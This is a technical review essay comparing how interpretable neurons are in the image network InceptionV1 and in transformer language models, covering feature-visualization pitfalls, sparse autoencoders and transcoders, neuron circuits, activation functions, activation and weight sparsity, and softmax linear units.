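Neurons in InceptionV1 are usually judged by their top photographs and their feature visualizations, and both kinds of evidence have problems. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a feature visualization can be unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They wired six units together in InceptionV1. Three of them were the network's output unit for feathers, its output unit for a different category, such as donuts, and a small classifier that distinguished photographs from generated images with 99.49% accuracy. The classifier let the feather signal through for photographs and the donut signal through for generated images. The combined unit therefore responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization showed a donut. When they scrambled the visualizations of the entire last layer in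 this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also manipulated the visualizations without a classifier. Generated images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units to another network, ResNet-50, that don't activate on photographs and respond only to such extreme inputs. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly identical feature visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

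The test by Geirhos and colleagues on unmodified networks matters more here, because ordinary networks are not built to deceive anyone. If a generated image shows what a network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues used the similarity between two photographs of the same class as the highest similarity to expect. They found that the network processes generated images largely along different paths from photographs. They also proved that feature visualization can be guaranteed to work only for a very small set of functions, so there is no guarantee for a network we know nothing else about.

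A generated image can take an unusual path through the network and still be informative. Drawings of curves hardly resemble photographs, yet tests with them led to the same conclusion about what the curve neurons detect as the photographs and the weights did. This criticism therefore does little to weaken the evidence about curve neurons. It does more to weaken the labels that people gave to other neurons within seconds. Without the generated image, those labels rest mainly on the photographs that activated each neuron most strongly, although the weights between related families of neurons give some of them extra support.

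### Looking for a scale that fits both networks

To find out how much of the gap is real, we would need to score neurons in both kinds of network with the same test, but many tests suit only one kind. *PURE* (2024) describes a measure for image networks that uses the 100 images that most excite a neuron. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each image into a vector. If the vectors form two tight groups that lie far apart, the neuron probably has two meanings. The measure is less reliable for neurons with three meanings because it always splits the images into two groups. Distances between images in CLIP's space also have no obvious equivalent for passages of text, so researchers cannot compare these scores with scores from a language model.

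Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture came closer to a shared test in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). They started from the fact that a ReLU neuron divides the space of possible inputs in two, staying off on one side and passing on a weighted sum on the other. Several layers of these neurons cut the space into a vast number of regions, called polytopes, and the network acts as a single linear function plus a constant within each one. The network usually treats inputs in neighbouring regions similarly. Black and colleagues inferred that a small enough area of the space should have one meaning, even if the individual neurons have several.

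To check this, they took activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLP layers of the language model GPT-2 small, and grouped nearby activation vectors using the same algorithm. In both networks, most groups had a single meaning. Some groups in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some in GPT-2 to strings of DNA code or specific emotional states. They also found directions with largely consistent meanings in both networks.

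The experiment treats the two networks alike, but it doesn't compare their neurons. It groups whole activation vectors, which combine the activity of every neuron in the layer. Any network that does its job well will give similar inputs similar vectors, and this is also why random directions in BERT looked meaningful. Black and colleagues described the groups without giving either network a score, and the individual neurons still looked highly polysemantic to them. The experiment suggests that layers in both networks arrange inputs by meaning. If so, the two networks may differ mainly in how well that arrangement lines up with single neurons.

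### Scores from language models

Researchers now use language models to do much of the reading needed to interpret other language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) traces the idea to Bills and colleagues, who used language models to interpret neurons in 2023. In current versions, one model reads texts that activate a unit and explains what they have in common. For a detection score, a model then reads the explanation and some sentences, and predicts whether each sentence contains a token that activates the unit. An accurate explanation leads to many correct predictions. The method is cheap enough to use on a large scale. Explaining and scoring 540 units of sparse autoencoders for the model Llama 3.2 1B cost about $50.

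The scoring software in that study came from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They hold that neuron activations usually have no simple interpretation and that sparse autoencoder units are easier to interpret. The automated scores support this view, since sparse autoencoder units score higher than neurons. In a later comparison by Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose, transcoder units scored higher still.

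These scores probably underrate neurons somewhat. Training forces a sparse autoencoder's units to be inactive on most inputs, so an explanation needs to cover only the few cases in which a unit fires. A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, and its positive and negative activations can have different meanings, so a single explanation of all its activity is bound to score badly. A low score could therefore mean that the neuron responds to a mix of things, or that the test gives weak activity as much weight as strong activity.

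### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues started from a task instead and counted how many neurons a model needs for it. The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons.

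They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones as the circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's ability remained:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. In a reverse test, they fixed only the circuit's neurons and checked whether the model lost the ability to choose the correct verb form.

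About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These counts treat the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two neurons. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder units were no sparser at the same faithfulness.

One reason earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders is that many treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, the vector that W_out produces, as neurons. This vector has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from the neurons' activations. So part of the evidence against transformer neurons concerned units that are not neurons in the sense used here, as in the BERT study.

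Earlier comparisons also estimated each unit's effect with a noisy method, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many steps between two inputs. When Arora and colleagues instead estimated effects by replacing each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input, the remaining difference between neurons and sparse autoencoders disappeared.

They also looked at what some of the neurons mean. When the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, their method picked out 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. They chose 23 by hand whose machine-written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state"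 changed the model's top answer. Adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

This shows that a few neurons can do a task, but those neurons may do other things in other texts. The three mixed neurons that together picked out "social security" in Pythia would also count as a small circuit. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, but some fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" has a description about words that end in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

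### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder learns its own units for describing an MLP layer, so we can check whether they match the model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* for 13 openly available transcoders of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to gu. Its gradient with respect to the input is then

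∇a ≈ u w_gate + g w_up.

If g and u are about the same size, the neuron is most sensitive to the direction w_up + w_gate when u is positive, and to w_up − w_gate when u is negative. These two directions are roughly perpendicular in the models studied, so a neuron's positive and negative activations can easily have unrelated meanings.

Researchers compared the direction that activates each transcoder feature, and the direction it writes, with the corresponding directions of the layer's neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if both of its directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold with those of the same neuron. Transcoders aren't trained to copy neurons, so when a feature matches a neuron, that neuron was probably already a good unit for a sparse description of the layer.

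The copies were a minority of the features, but on average they fired more than ten times as often as the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main claim is that copies account for over half of all feature activations in late layers, but the share depends on the threshold and the layers. With a threshold of 0.6 and a single layer about two thirds of the way through each model, it ranged from 38.0% to 82.8%. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of the layers, it ranged from 14% to 59% and was above half for 7 of the 13 transcoders. A safer summary would be that copies account for about half of activations, with large differences between models.

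Features that copy neurons also seem more reliable than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. At a width of about 32,000 features, 9,800 features appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were copies. They also measured how well each transcoder reproduces the way the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. The copies alone did about as well as the full transcoder, with a similarity of 0.3 (1 is a perfect match), while the other features alone reached about 0.05.

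One result doesn't fit this pattern. With a different training method and a width of 262,000 features, about 67,000 features appeared in both runs, although the transcoder had only about 13,000 copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest. If those features are real, the layer represents a good deal that its neurons don't capture.

### Strong and weak activations

Their sorting test directly measured how mixed the neurons are. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. This is easy if each unit has a single clear meaning. When the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, the model did about as well on neurons in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B as on transcoder features. When they came from across the range of activations, it did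 noticeably worse on the neurons.

One would expect this pattern from neurons that respond to one thing when strongly active and to several things when weakly active. InceptionV1's curve neuron 379 shows a milder version. Its strong activations came almost entirely from curves, but the causes of many of its weak ones were hard to identify. The two results come from different tests, so we can't use them to judge which neuron responds more consistently to one thing. The sorting test would work just as well with photographs, and running it on InceptionV1 would give a much fairer comparison.

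The weak activations matter only to the extent that the model uses them. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations at each token, typically a few dozen per layer, and added a linear correction to the layer's output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers did. It reproduced the layer's output less accurately, which suggests that part of what transcoders capture has little effect on predictions. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to match the layer's output.

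Even in late layers, some strongly active neurons respond to a mix of things. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 fire. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted", "teddy" and "red". One transcoder feature for "red" closely matches a weighted sum of four neurons, with the largest weights on the "red" and "transparent" neuron and the colour-word neuron. InceptionV1 similarly represents cars using neurons that also detect dogs.

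### Word pairs and early layers

Neurons do worst on rare features. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security", and looked in the first six layers for the single unit that best detected each one. They checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the pairs when the unit was a transcoder feature and for 0.0% when it was a neuron. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%. The transcoder's lead depends on how it was trained, since a plainer transcoder for the same Qwen model reached only 2.6%.

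A neuron that fails this test may still fire on the pair, but it responds more strongly to something else. Groups of neurons carried the information well. Probes using eight neurons almost always scored a text with the pair above one without it, and were right at least 98% of the time in each of the six layers. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same pattern for 21 compound terms in Pythia, and it holds here for many more pairs in newer models.

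A mixture-of-experts model did better. Its MLP layers contain separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the router picks 8 of 128 experts, which have 704 neurons each, and a shared block of 2,112 neurons works on every token. The best neuron's top text contained the pair in 20.1% of cases when that neuron came from the routed experts, and in 0.9% when it came from the shared block. The routed experts in one layer have about 90,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Having more neurons may leave room for rarer features, but the router also keeps most of them silent on each token, and this test can't separate the two effects.

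Transcoders also copy fewer neurons in early layers, at least among the units that matter for predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced which transcoder features contributed to a model's next word. In the last third of the layers, at least 40% of these features were copies of neurons for every transcoder but one, which had about 38%. In the first third, at most 33% were copies. The trend is less regular across all activations. In Qwen 3 1.7B, for example, copies accounted for 26% of activations in the first half of the layers and 14% in the second.

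### What the newer tests leave open

A language model judged every case in the sorting test, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not systematically test human judgments. They mostly used English text and base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants. They studied only strong activations, and they are unsure whether the models use the features for word pairs and colours that transcoders find. They say their results help explain why learned features get higher automated scores than neurons, but do not remove the difference.

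The results from Arora and colleagues and from Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that people underrated transformer neurons, particularly in late layers. Neither group tested an image network, so the results don't show how much more interpretable InceptionV1's neurons were. The newer models also have gated neurons, while Geva and colleagues studied ReLU neurons and Gurnee and colleagues studied GELU neurons, so some of the improvement may come from the type of neuron. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let an MLP layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse.

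## ReLU, GELU and how many neurons are silent

The activation function may explain why neurons looked more interpretable in convolutional networks. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia, two transformer families in which researchers have looked for interpretable neurons, use GELU. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately makes the neuron axes special, so training tends to align features with neurons. ReLU turns every negative input into exactly zero, while GELU lets small negative values through. ReLU should therefore separate neurons more sharply and make them easier to interpret.

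Experiments on image networks mostly support the claim that features tend to align with neurons. The rest of the argument is weaker, because GELU also acts on each neuron separately and researchers have found many mixed neurons in language models that use ReLU.

### What the two functions do

The formulas are

ReLU(x) = max(0, x),

GELU(x) = x Φ(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

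| x | ReLU(x) | GELU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 |

At these four inputs, the sigmoid version differs from the exact GELU by less than 0.02. GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 when x is about −0.75, and it approaches zero as x becomes more negative. A strongly negative input therefore silences a GELU neuron almost as completely as a ReLU neuron. Gerstner and Schütze describe GELU as a smooth approximation of ReLU that works better in practice, and many researchers think this is because smooth functions are easier to train.

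A GELU layer has a privileged basis, as a ReLU layer does, because applying GELU and then rotating the activations gives a different result from rotating first. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, GELU turns (1, −1) into (0.84, −0.16), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.48). Rotating first and then applying GELU gives (1.30, 0).

The remaining difference is that ReLU outputs exact zeros. This is convenient for researchers, who can ignore a silent ReLU neuron, whereas a GELU neuron with an input of −0.5 still adds a little to the layer's output. But it isn't clear why exact zeros should make the other neurons easier to interpret, and they might do the opposite. In the earlier example, three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, the other two give false readings of −0.5. ReLU removes these readings, while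 GELU leaves −0.15 of each. By removing interference more completely, ReLU makes it easier for a layer to store more features than it has neurons.

### Rotation experiments on image networks

If the neuron axes are special, then rotating a layer's activations should give directions that are harder to interpret. In the first well-known test of this, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit of an image network, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the images for single units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's space as a whole, not in its individual units.

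Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, they marked the areas of the images where it fired most strongly and measured how well these overlapped with the labelled areas. They counted the channel as a detector for a concept if the overlap was large enough. They then rotated the layer at random and counted again. The rotation can be undone, so it loses no information, but the rotated layer had far fewer detectors.

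I give the second result more weight, because the first depends on people finding a pattern in a list of top-activating images. Bolukbasi and colleagues later showed that this is unreliable in BERT, where annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for coordinates. Bau and colleagues fixed their concepts before looking at the channels, so nobody could invent a concept to fit. Their test can miss channels that detect something not on their list, but this limitation applies equally before and after the rotation.

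The rotation result shows only that neurons are more interpretable than random directions, and some other set of directions could be better than neurons. It also doesn't show that ReLU is responsible, since the same should happen to some extent with any function that acts on neurons separately. Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons in Pythia, which uses GELU, also detected compound terms better than random directions did. They used a different test from Bau and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two results which function aligns features with neurons more strongly.

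### A small language model with ReLU

ReLU is not enough to give a language model clean neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied one with a single attention layer followed by a single MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Its neurons were still polysemantic. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

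They then trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 units, or eight for each neuron. One author, Adam Jermyn, scored both units and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from 11 evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum activation, because looking only at a neuron's strongest examples can miss its other meanings. His score was based on how confident he was in his explanation, how well the activations fitted it, how specific they were, and whether the unit's or neuron's effect on the next word made sense.

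He scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and autoencoder units. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that he could not guess what it represented. The median interval for the autoencoder units scored 12, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The autoencoder units also did better in automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation for each unit and neuron, then used it to guess which words that unit or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for autoencoder units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

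One autoencoder unit fires for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the unit, and 98% of those that activate it above 5. This feature is almost impossible to see in individual neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them. The neuron whose activity best matched the unit's responds to several non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are natural features to store in superposition, because a passage is rarely in two of them at once.

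So ReLU alone doesn't make neurons monosemantic. It could still help, but the group didn't train a matching GELU model to check. The model also has only 512 neurons to handle every kind of text, so one might expect mixed neurons with any activation function. And Jermyn's test was harder than the one most InceptionV1 neurons have passed, because it covered the whole range of activations. A fairer test would change only the activation function and judge both models the same way, as Elhage and colleagues did with softmax linear units.

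### Larger models with ReLU

Geva and colleagues' 16-layer transformer also used ReLU, and its neurons averaged 3.6 patterns each. The OPT models, a family of language models from Meta, use ReLU at a much larger scale. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looks only at whether each OPT neuron fires on a given token. ReLU outputs exactly zero when a neuron doesn't fire, so deciding whether it fired doesn't require choosing a threshold.

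Larger OPT models had more neurons that specialised in particular tokens or sequences of two or three tokens, and the difference was greatest for the longer sequences. Each layer mostly covered sequences that earlier layers did not. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) report in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that some of these token detectors suppress repetitions.

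Other OPT neurons respond to position. Some fire only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever its topic. *Neurons in Large Language Models* finds position neurons using mutual information, which measures how much knowing a token's position helps predict a neuron's activity. The paper uses 2,048-token texts from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. A neuron that responds to position has a clear meaning, but someone looking for a shared topic in its top examples would probably call it uninterpretable.

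These results show that large ReLU models have some neurons with simple meanings. Pythia, which uses GELU, has such neurons too, including its French neuron. Neither the OPT nor the Pythia results include a comparison of models that differ only in activation function, so we can't use them to estimate how much ReLU helps.

### Gated neurons and their two signs

Most current language models use gated activation functions instead of plain ReLU or GELU. In these functions, a neuron's activation is the product σ(g) u described earlier. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, where σ is Swish, a smooth function much like GELU. Gemma uses GEGLU, where σ is GELU.

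A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector to the residual stream, while a gated neuron can also subtract it because its activation can be negative. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb is likely to come next, and whose other input vector and output vector both point towards the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens the existing prediction about "review" by adding the output vector if "review" is already a likely next word and subtracting it if "review" is unlikely.

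The choice of which case counts as positive is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both w_up and the output vector flips the sign of the neuron's activation but doesn't change what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A list of a ReLU neuron's highest activations at least covers the kind of input that makes it fire, but the same list for a gated neuron might leave out half of what it does. This is why Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each gated neuron as two units.

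But a neuron's two input vectors needn't stand for unrelated things. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights of neurons in 12 models and found many in which the gate vector and the other input vector were nearly perpendicular but seemed to represent the same concept. They call this "double checking". They also found that in the early and middle layers, w_up and the output vector tended to point in similar directions, so the neurons strengthened what they detected. In late layers, the two tended to point in opposite directions, so the neurons removed it.

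Unlike ReLU, gated functions have no exact zeros, and a single gated neuron can have two strong responses with different meanings. Yet the newer tests in which transformer neurons did best, those of Arora and colleagues and of Shabalin and Piotrowski, used gated models. The neurons did well partly because those tests examined them more carefully, but their results still make it hard to believe that interpretable neurons require ReLU.

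### How many neurons fire at once

Interpretability may depend on how many neurons are active at a time, not on the precise shape of the activation function. InceptionV1's neurons might be easier to interpret because fewer of them fire at once.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of active neurons in several kinds of trained ReLU network, counting a neuron as active if its output was above zero. At the start of training, about half the neurons in a layer were active, as expected with random weights. By the end, only about 3% were active in T5-Base, a language model from Google, with the share ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across its layers.

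| Network | Kind of data | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, a transformer | text | about 3% on average |
| BERT Base and Large, transformers | text | under 10% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | images | about 6.3% on average |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, convolutional | images | over 10% in every layer |

The convolutional networks have the largest share of active neurons in these measurements, the opposite of what we would expect if activation sparsity explained the gap. The image transformer in the table is closer to the language models than to the convolutional networks, so the difference seems to come more from the architecture than from the kind of data. Li and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which ResNets use to rescale a layer's values before the activation function, but removing it left the share of active neurons about the same in most layers.

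Li and colleagues measured ResNets, not InceptionV1, though both are convolutional networks with ReLU. Transformers also differ a lot from one another. In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, which is more than in T5 and similar to a ResNet. Still, there is no sign that convolutional networks have unusually quiet neurons. Curve neuron 379, one of the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1, fires on 11% of image patches, while about 93.5% of neurons in the first layer of a trained T5 model fire on less than 10% of tokens.

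Models with GELU have no exact zeros to count, but Li and colleagues compared the inputs to the activation function in ReLU and GELU versions of BERT. The inputs had similar distributions and were mostly negative, so GELU neurons usually output a value between −0.17 and 0. They also replaced GELU with ReLU in the image transformer so that they could count zeros, and its accuracy on about 21,000 image categories fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

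### Why silence does not imply a single meaning

A neuron can be silent on 99% of inputs and still respond to two unrelated things in the remaining 1%. Li and colleagues found that silence doesn't depend on the network having learned anything meaningful. They trained some image transformers on photographs with random labels and others on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active. When both the images and the labels were random and the model never saw the same example twice, between 10% and 20% of neurons were active in some middle layers, still well below the 50% at the start of training.

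"The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon" suggests that training itself causes most neurons to be silent. For a simplified network with random output weights, it proves that the gradient of the loss with respect to any positive activation is positive on average. Gradient descent therefore tends to reduce positive activations, whatever the data is. The proof covers only the start of training, because the weights later come to depend on the labels, but in practice the share of active neurons falls early and stays low.

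A network can also perform almost as well with very few active neurons. Li and colleagues trained transformers that kept only the k largest activations in each MLP layer and set the others to zero. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters has 16,384 neurons per layer, and keeping only 128 of them active reduced its accuracy by about 0.3%. They didn't examine whether the active neurons were easier to interpret.

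Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the limit of activation sparsity. This rules out superposition, because a feature can't be spread over several neurons that fire together. They expected the neurons to be interpretable and the models to make worse predictions, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained this with a small example. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the data has four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together. Each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in that case, but has to guess among three tokens in the others. Its average loss is

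¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its average loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The neuron with two meanings gives a lower loss, so training favours it.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change to the architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic if it is trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting the next token. I think this goes somewhat further than the example supports. With four neurons, the model could give each feature its own neuron and reach zero loss, so the mixing depends on having too few neurons. Image classifiers such as InceptionV1 also train with a cross-entropy loss, so the argument can't explain why their neurons looked cleaner. But it does show that superposition is not the only cause of mixed neurons, so removing it is not enough.

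### Sparse weights

Weight sparsity measures how many of a network's connections are zero, and unlike activation sparsity, it is the same for every input. T5 has very few active neurons but almost no weights that are exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built models with sparse weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero, compared with about 1 in 4 activations.

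"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes a transformer similar to GPT-2, with GELU neurons, trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept during the first half of training. They reasoned that limiting each neuron to a few connections would make it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons. They also set all but the largest activations at each point in the network to zero, so some of the GELU neurons' activations were exactly zero.

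To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task.

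One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP layer has a neuron that responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another whose sign depends on which kind it is. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark. The circuit needs only nine connections, and its four main components have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

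Other circuits were harder to follow. In the circuit for counting nested brackets, the main components had 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues still understood it well enough to predict how it would fail. The circuit averages the evidence for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list dilutes the average and the model closes too few brackets. Long lists caused this error in the full model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability.

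Some neurons and other components in these circuits had a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not. In more complex tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several components that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition might be useful to the model, or that their models were too narrow. They also found that some activation sparsity helped but that too much worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are always more interpretable the less often they are active.

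A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they doubt that such models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. Their results also come from simple tasks on code written by other language models, and they chose the three circuits they studied by hand partly because they looked simple.

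Other researchers have since asked whether individual weights can also be interpreted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests the smallest Pythia model, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and one of Gao and colleagues' models. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually in the sparse models but not in the ordinary ones.

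Weight sparsity can make a transformer's neurons easier to understand, but it can't explain why InceptionV1's neurons looked interpretable. Each convolution in InceptionV1 connects every input channel to every output channel, and training doesn't force most of those weights to be zero.

### A few linear neurons at a time

Sparse activations are much cheaper than sparse weights, and in one recent design they improve performance. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP layer of a transformer with a very large pool of neurons that have no activation function. For each token, a small gating network gives every neuron a score and keeps the eight highest. If z is the layer's input and gᵢ is the score of neuron i, the output is

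Σ gᵢ (w_inᵢ · z) w_outᵢ,

where the sum runs over the eight chosen neurons. The full layer adds up several such sums, each with its own neurons. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the layer's parameters are active on any token.

In an ordinary layer, ReLU selects which neurons take part and makes the layer nonlinear. Here the gating network does both, and once it has selected the neurons, the rest of the layer is linear. Because the gating network selects individual neurons, the neuron axes are still special even though the neurons have no activation function.

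Schug compared the design with ordinary GELU layers, SwiGLU layers and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer, giving each the same amount of computation. He measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The new layers performed competitively at all four levels of computation. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, putting an activation function back raised perplexity from 18.19 to 20.64 with Swish, 20.84 with GELU and 21.09 with ReLU.

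The evidence that these layers are easier to interpret is more limited. It comes from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of stories in very simple English. Schug treated the neurons that the gating network chose for each token as a small circuit, and compared circuits by the similarity of their scores. Circuits for punctuation marks grouped together, as did those for forms of "to be", and circuits for names were close to those for pronouns. For the word "dog" in one sentence, the most similar circuits included some for other animals, but for "wore", even the closest circuits were quite different and had no obvious connection.

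Schug also reports that the circuits play a causal role when the model recalls facts, but he tested groups of neurons, not single ones. Similar inputs would activate similar groups even if each neuron had several unrelated meanings. Similarly, Black and colleagues found coherent groups of activations in GPT-2, although its individual neurons still looked mixed.

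## Softmax linear units: changing the activation function on purpose

A good test of the activation function's effect on interpretability would keep the transformer and its training text the same, change only the function, and have people judge both sets of neurons without knowing which is which. In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic came close to such a test. They designed a new function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), to discourage a layer from spreading a feature over many neurons, and tested that rather than comparing ReLU with GELU.

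Despite a lot of effort, they had made very little progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any model, and they suspected that superposition was the cause. They guessed that preventing superposition during training would be easier than undoing it afterwards.

### How the neurons compete

GELU multiplies a neuron's input by a fraction that depends only on that input. SoLU takes its fractions from softmax instead, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

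SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Here x is the list of inputs to all n neurons in the layer, so neuron i outputs

xᵢ e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)).

Because the fractions add up to 1, one neuron can keep more of its input only if the others keep less. This resembles lateral inhibition in the brain, where active nerve cells suppress their neighbours. Elhage and colleagues give three examples for a layer of four neurons:

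| Inputs | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | about (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | about (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

In the first row, e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, so each strong neuron gets 48% of the total and each weak one 2%. The strong neurons output 1.9 each and the weak ones almost nothing. The other two rows show why the function should favour features that lie along a single neuron's axis. A feature that uses one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread equally over four neurons keeps a quarter.

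Competition is stronger in a real layer because it has thousands of neurons. If 4,000 neurons compete and all but one have an input of zero, the remaining neuron needs an input of about 8.3 to pass on half of it. Elhage and colleagues applied the softmax separately to blocks of neurons in their larger models, because the layers were split across several chips. In informal experiments, this made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability.

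### The cost, and the extra LayerNorm

SoLU by itself seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts this drop, because a function that suppresses activity spread across many neurons will lose some of the extra features.

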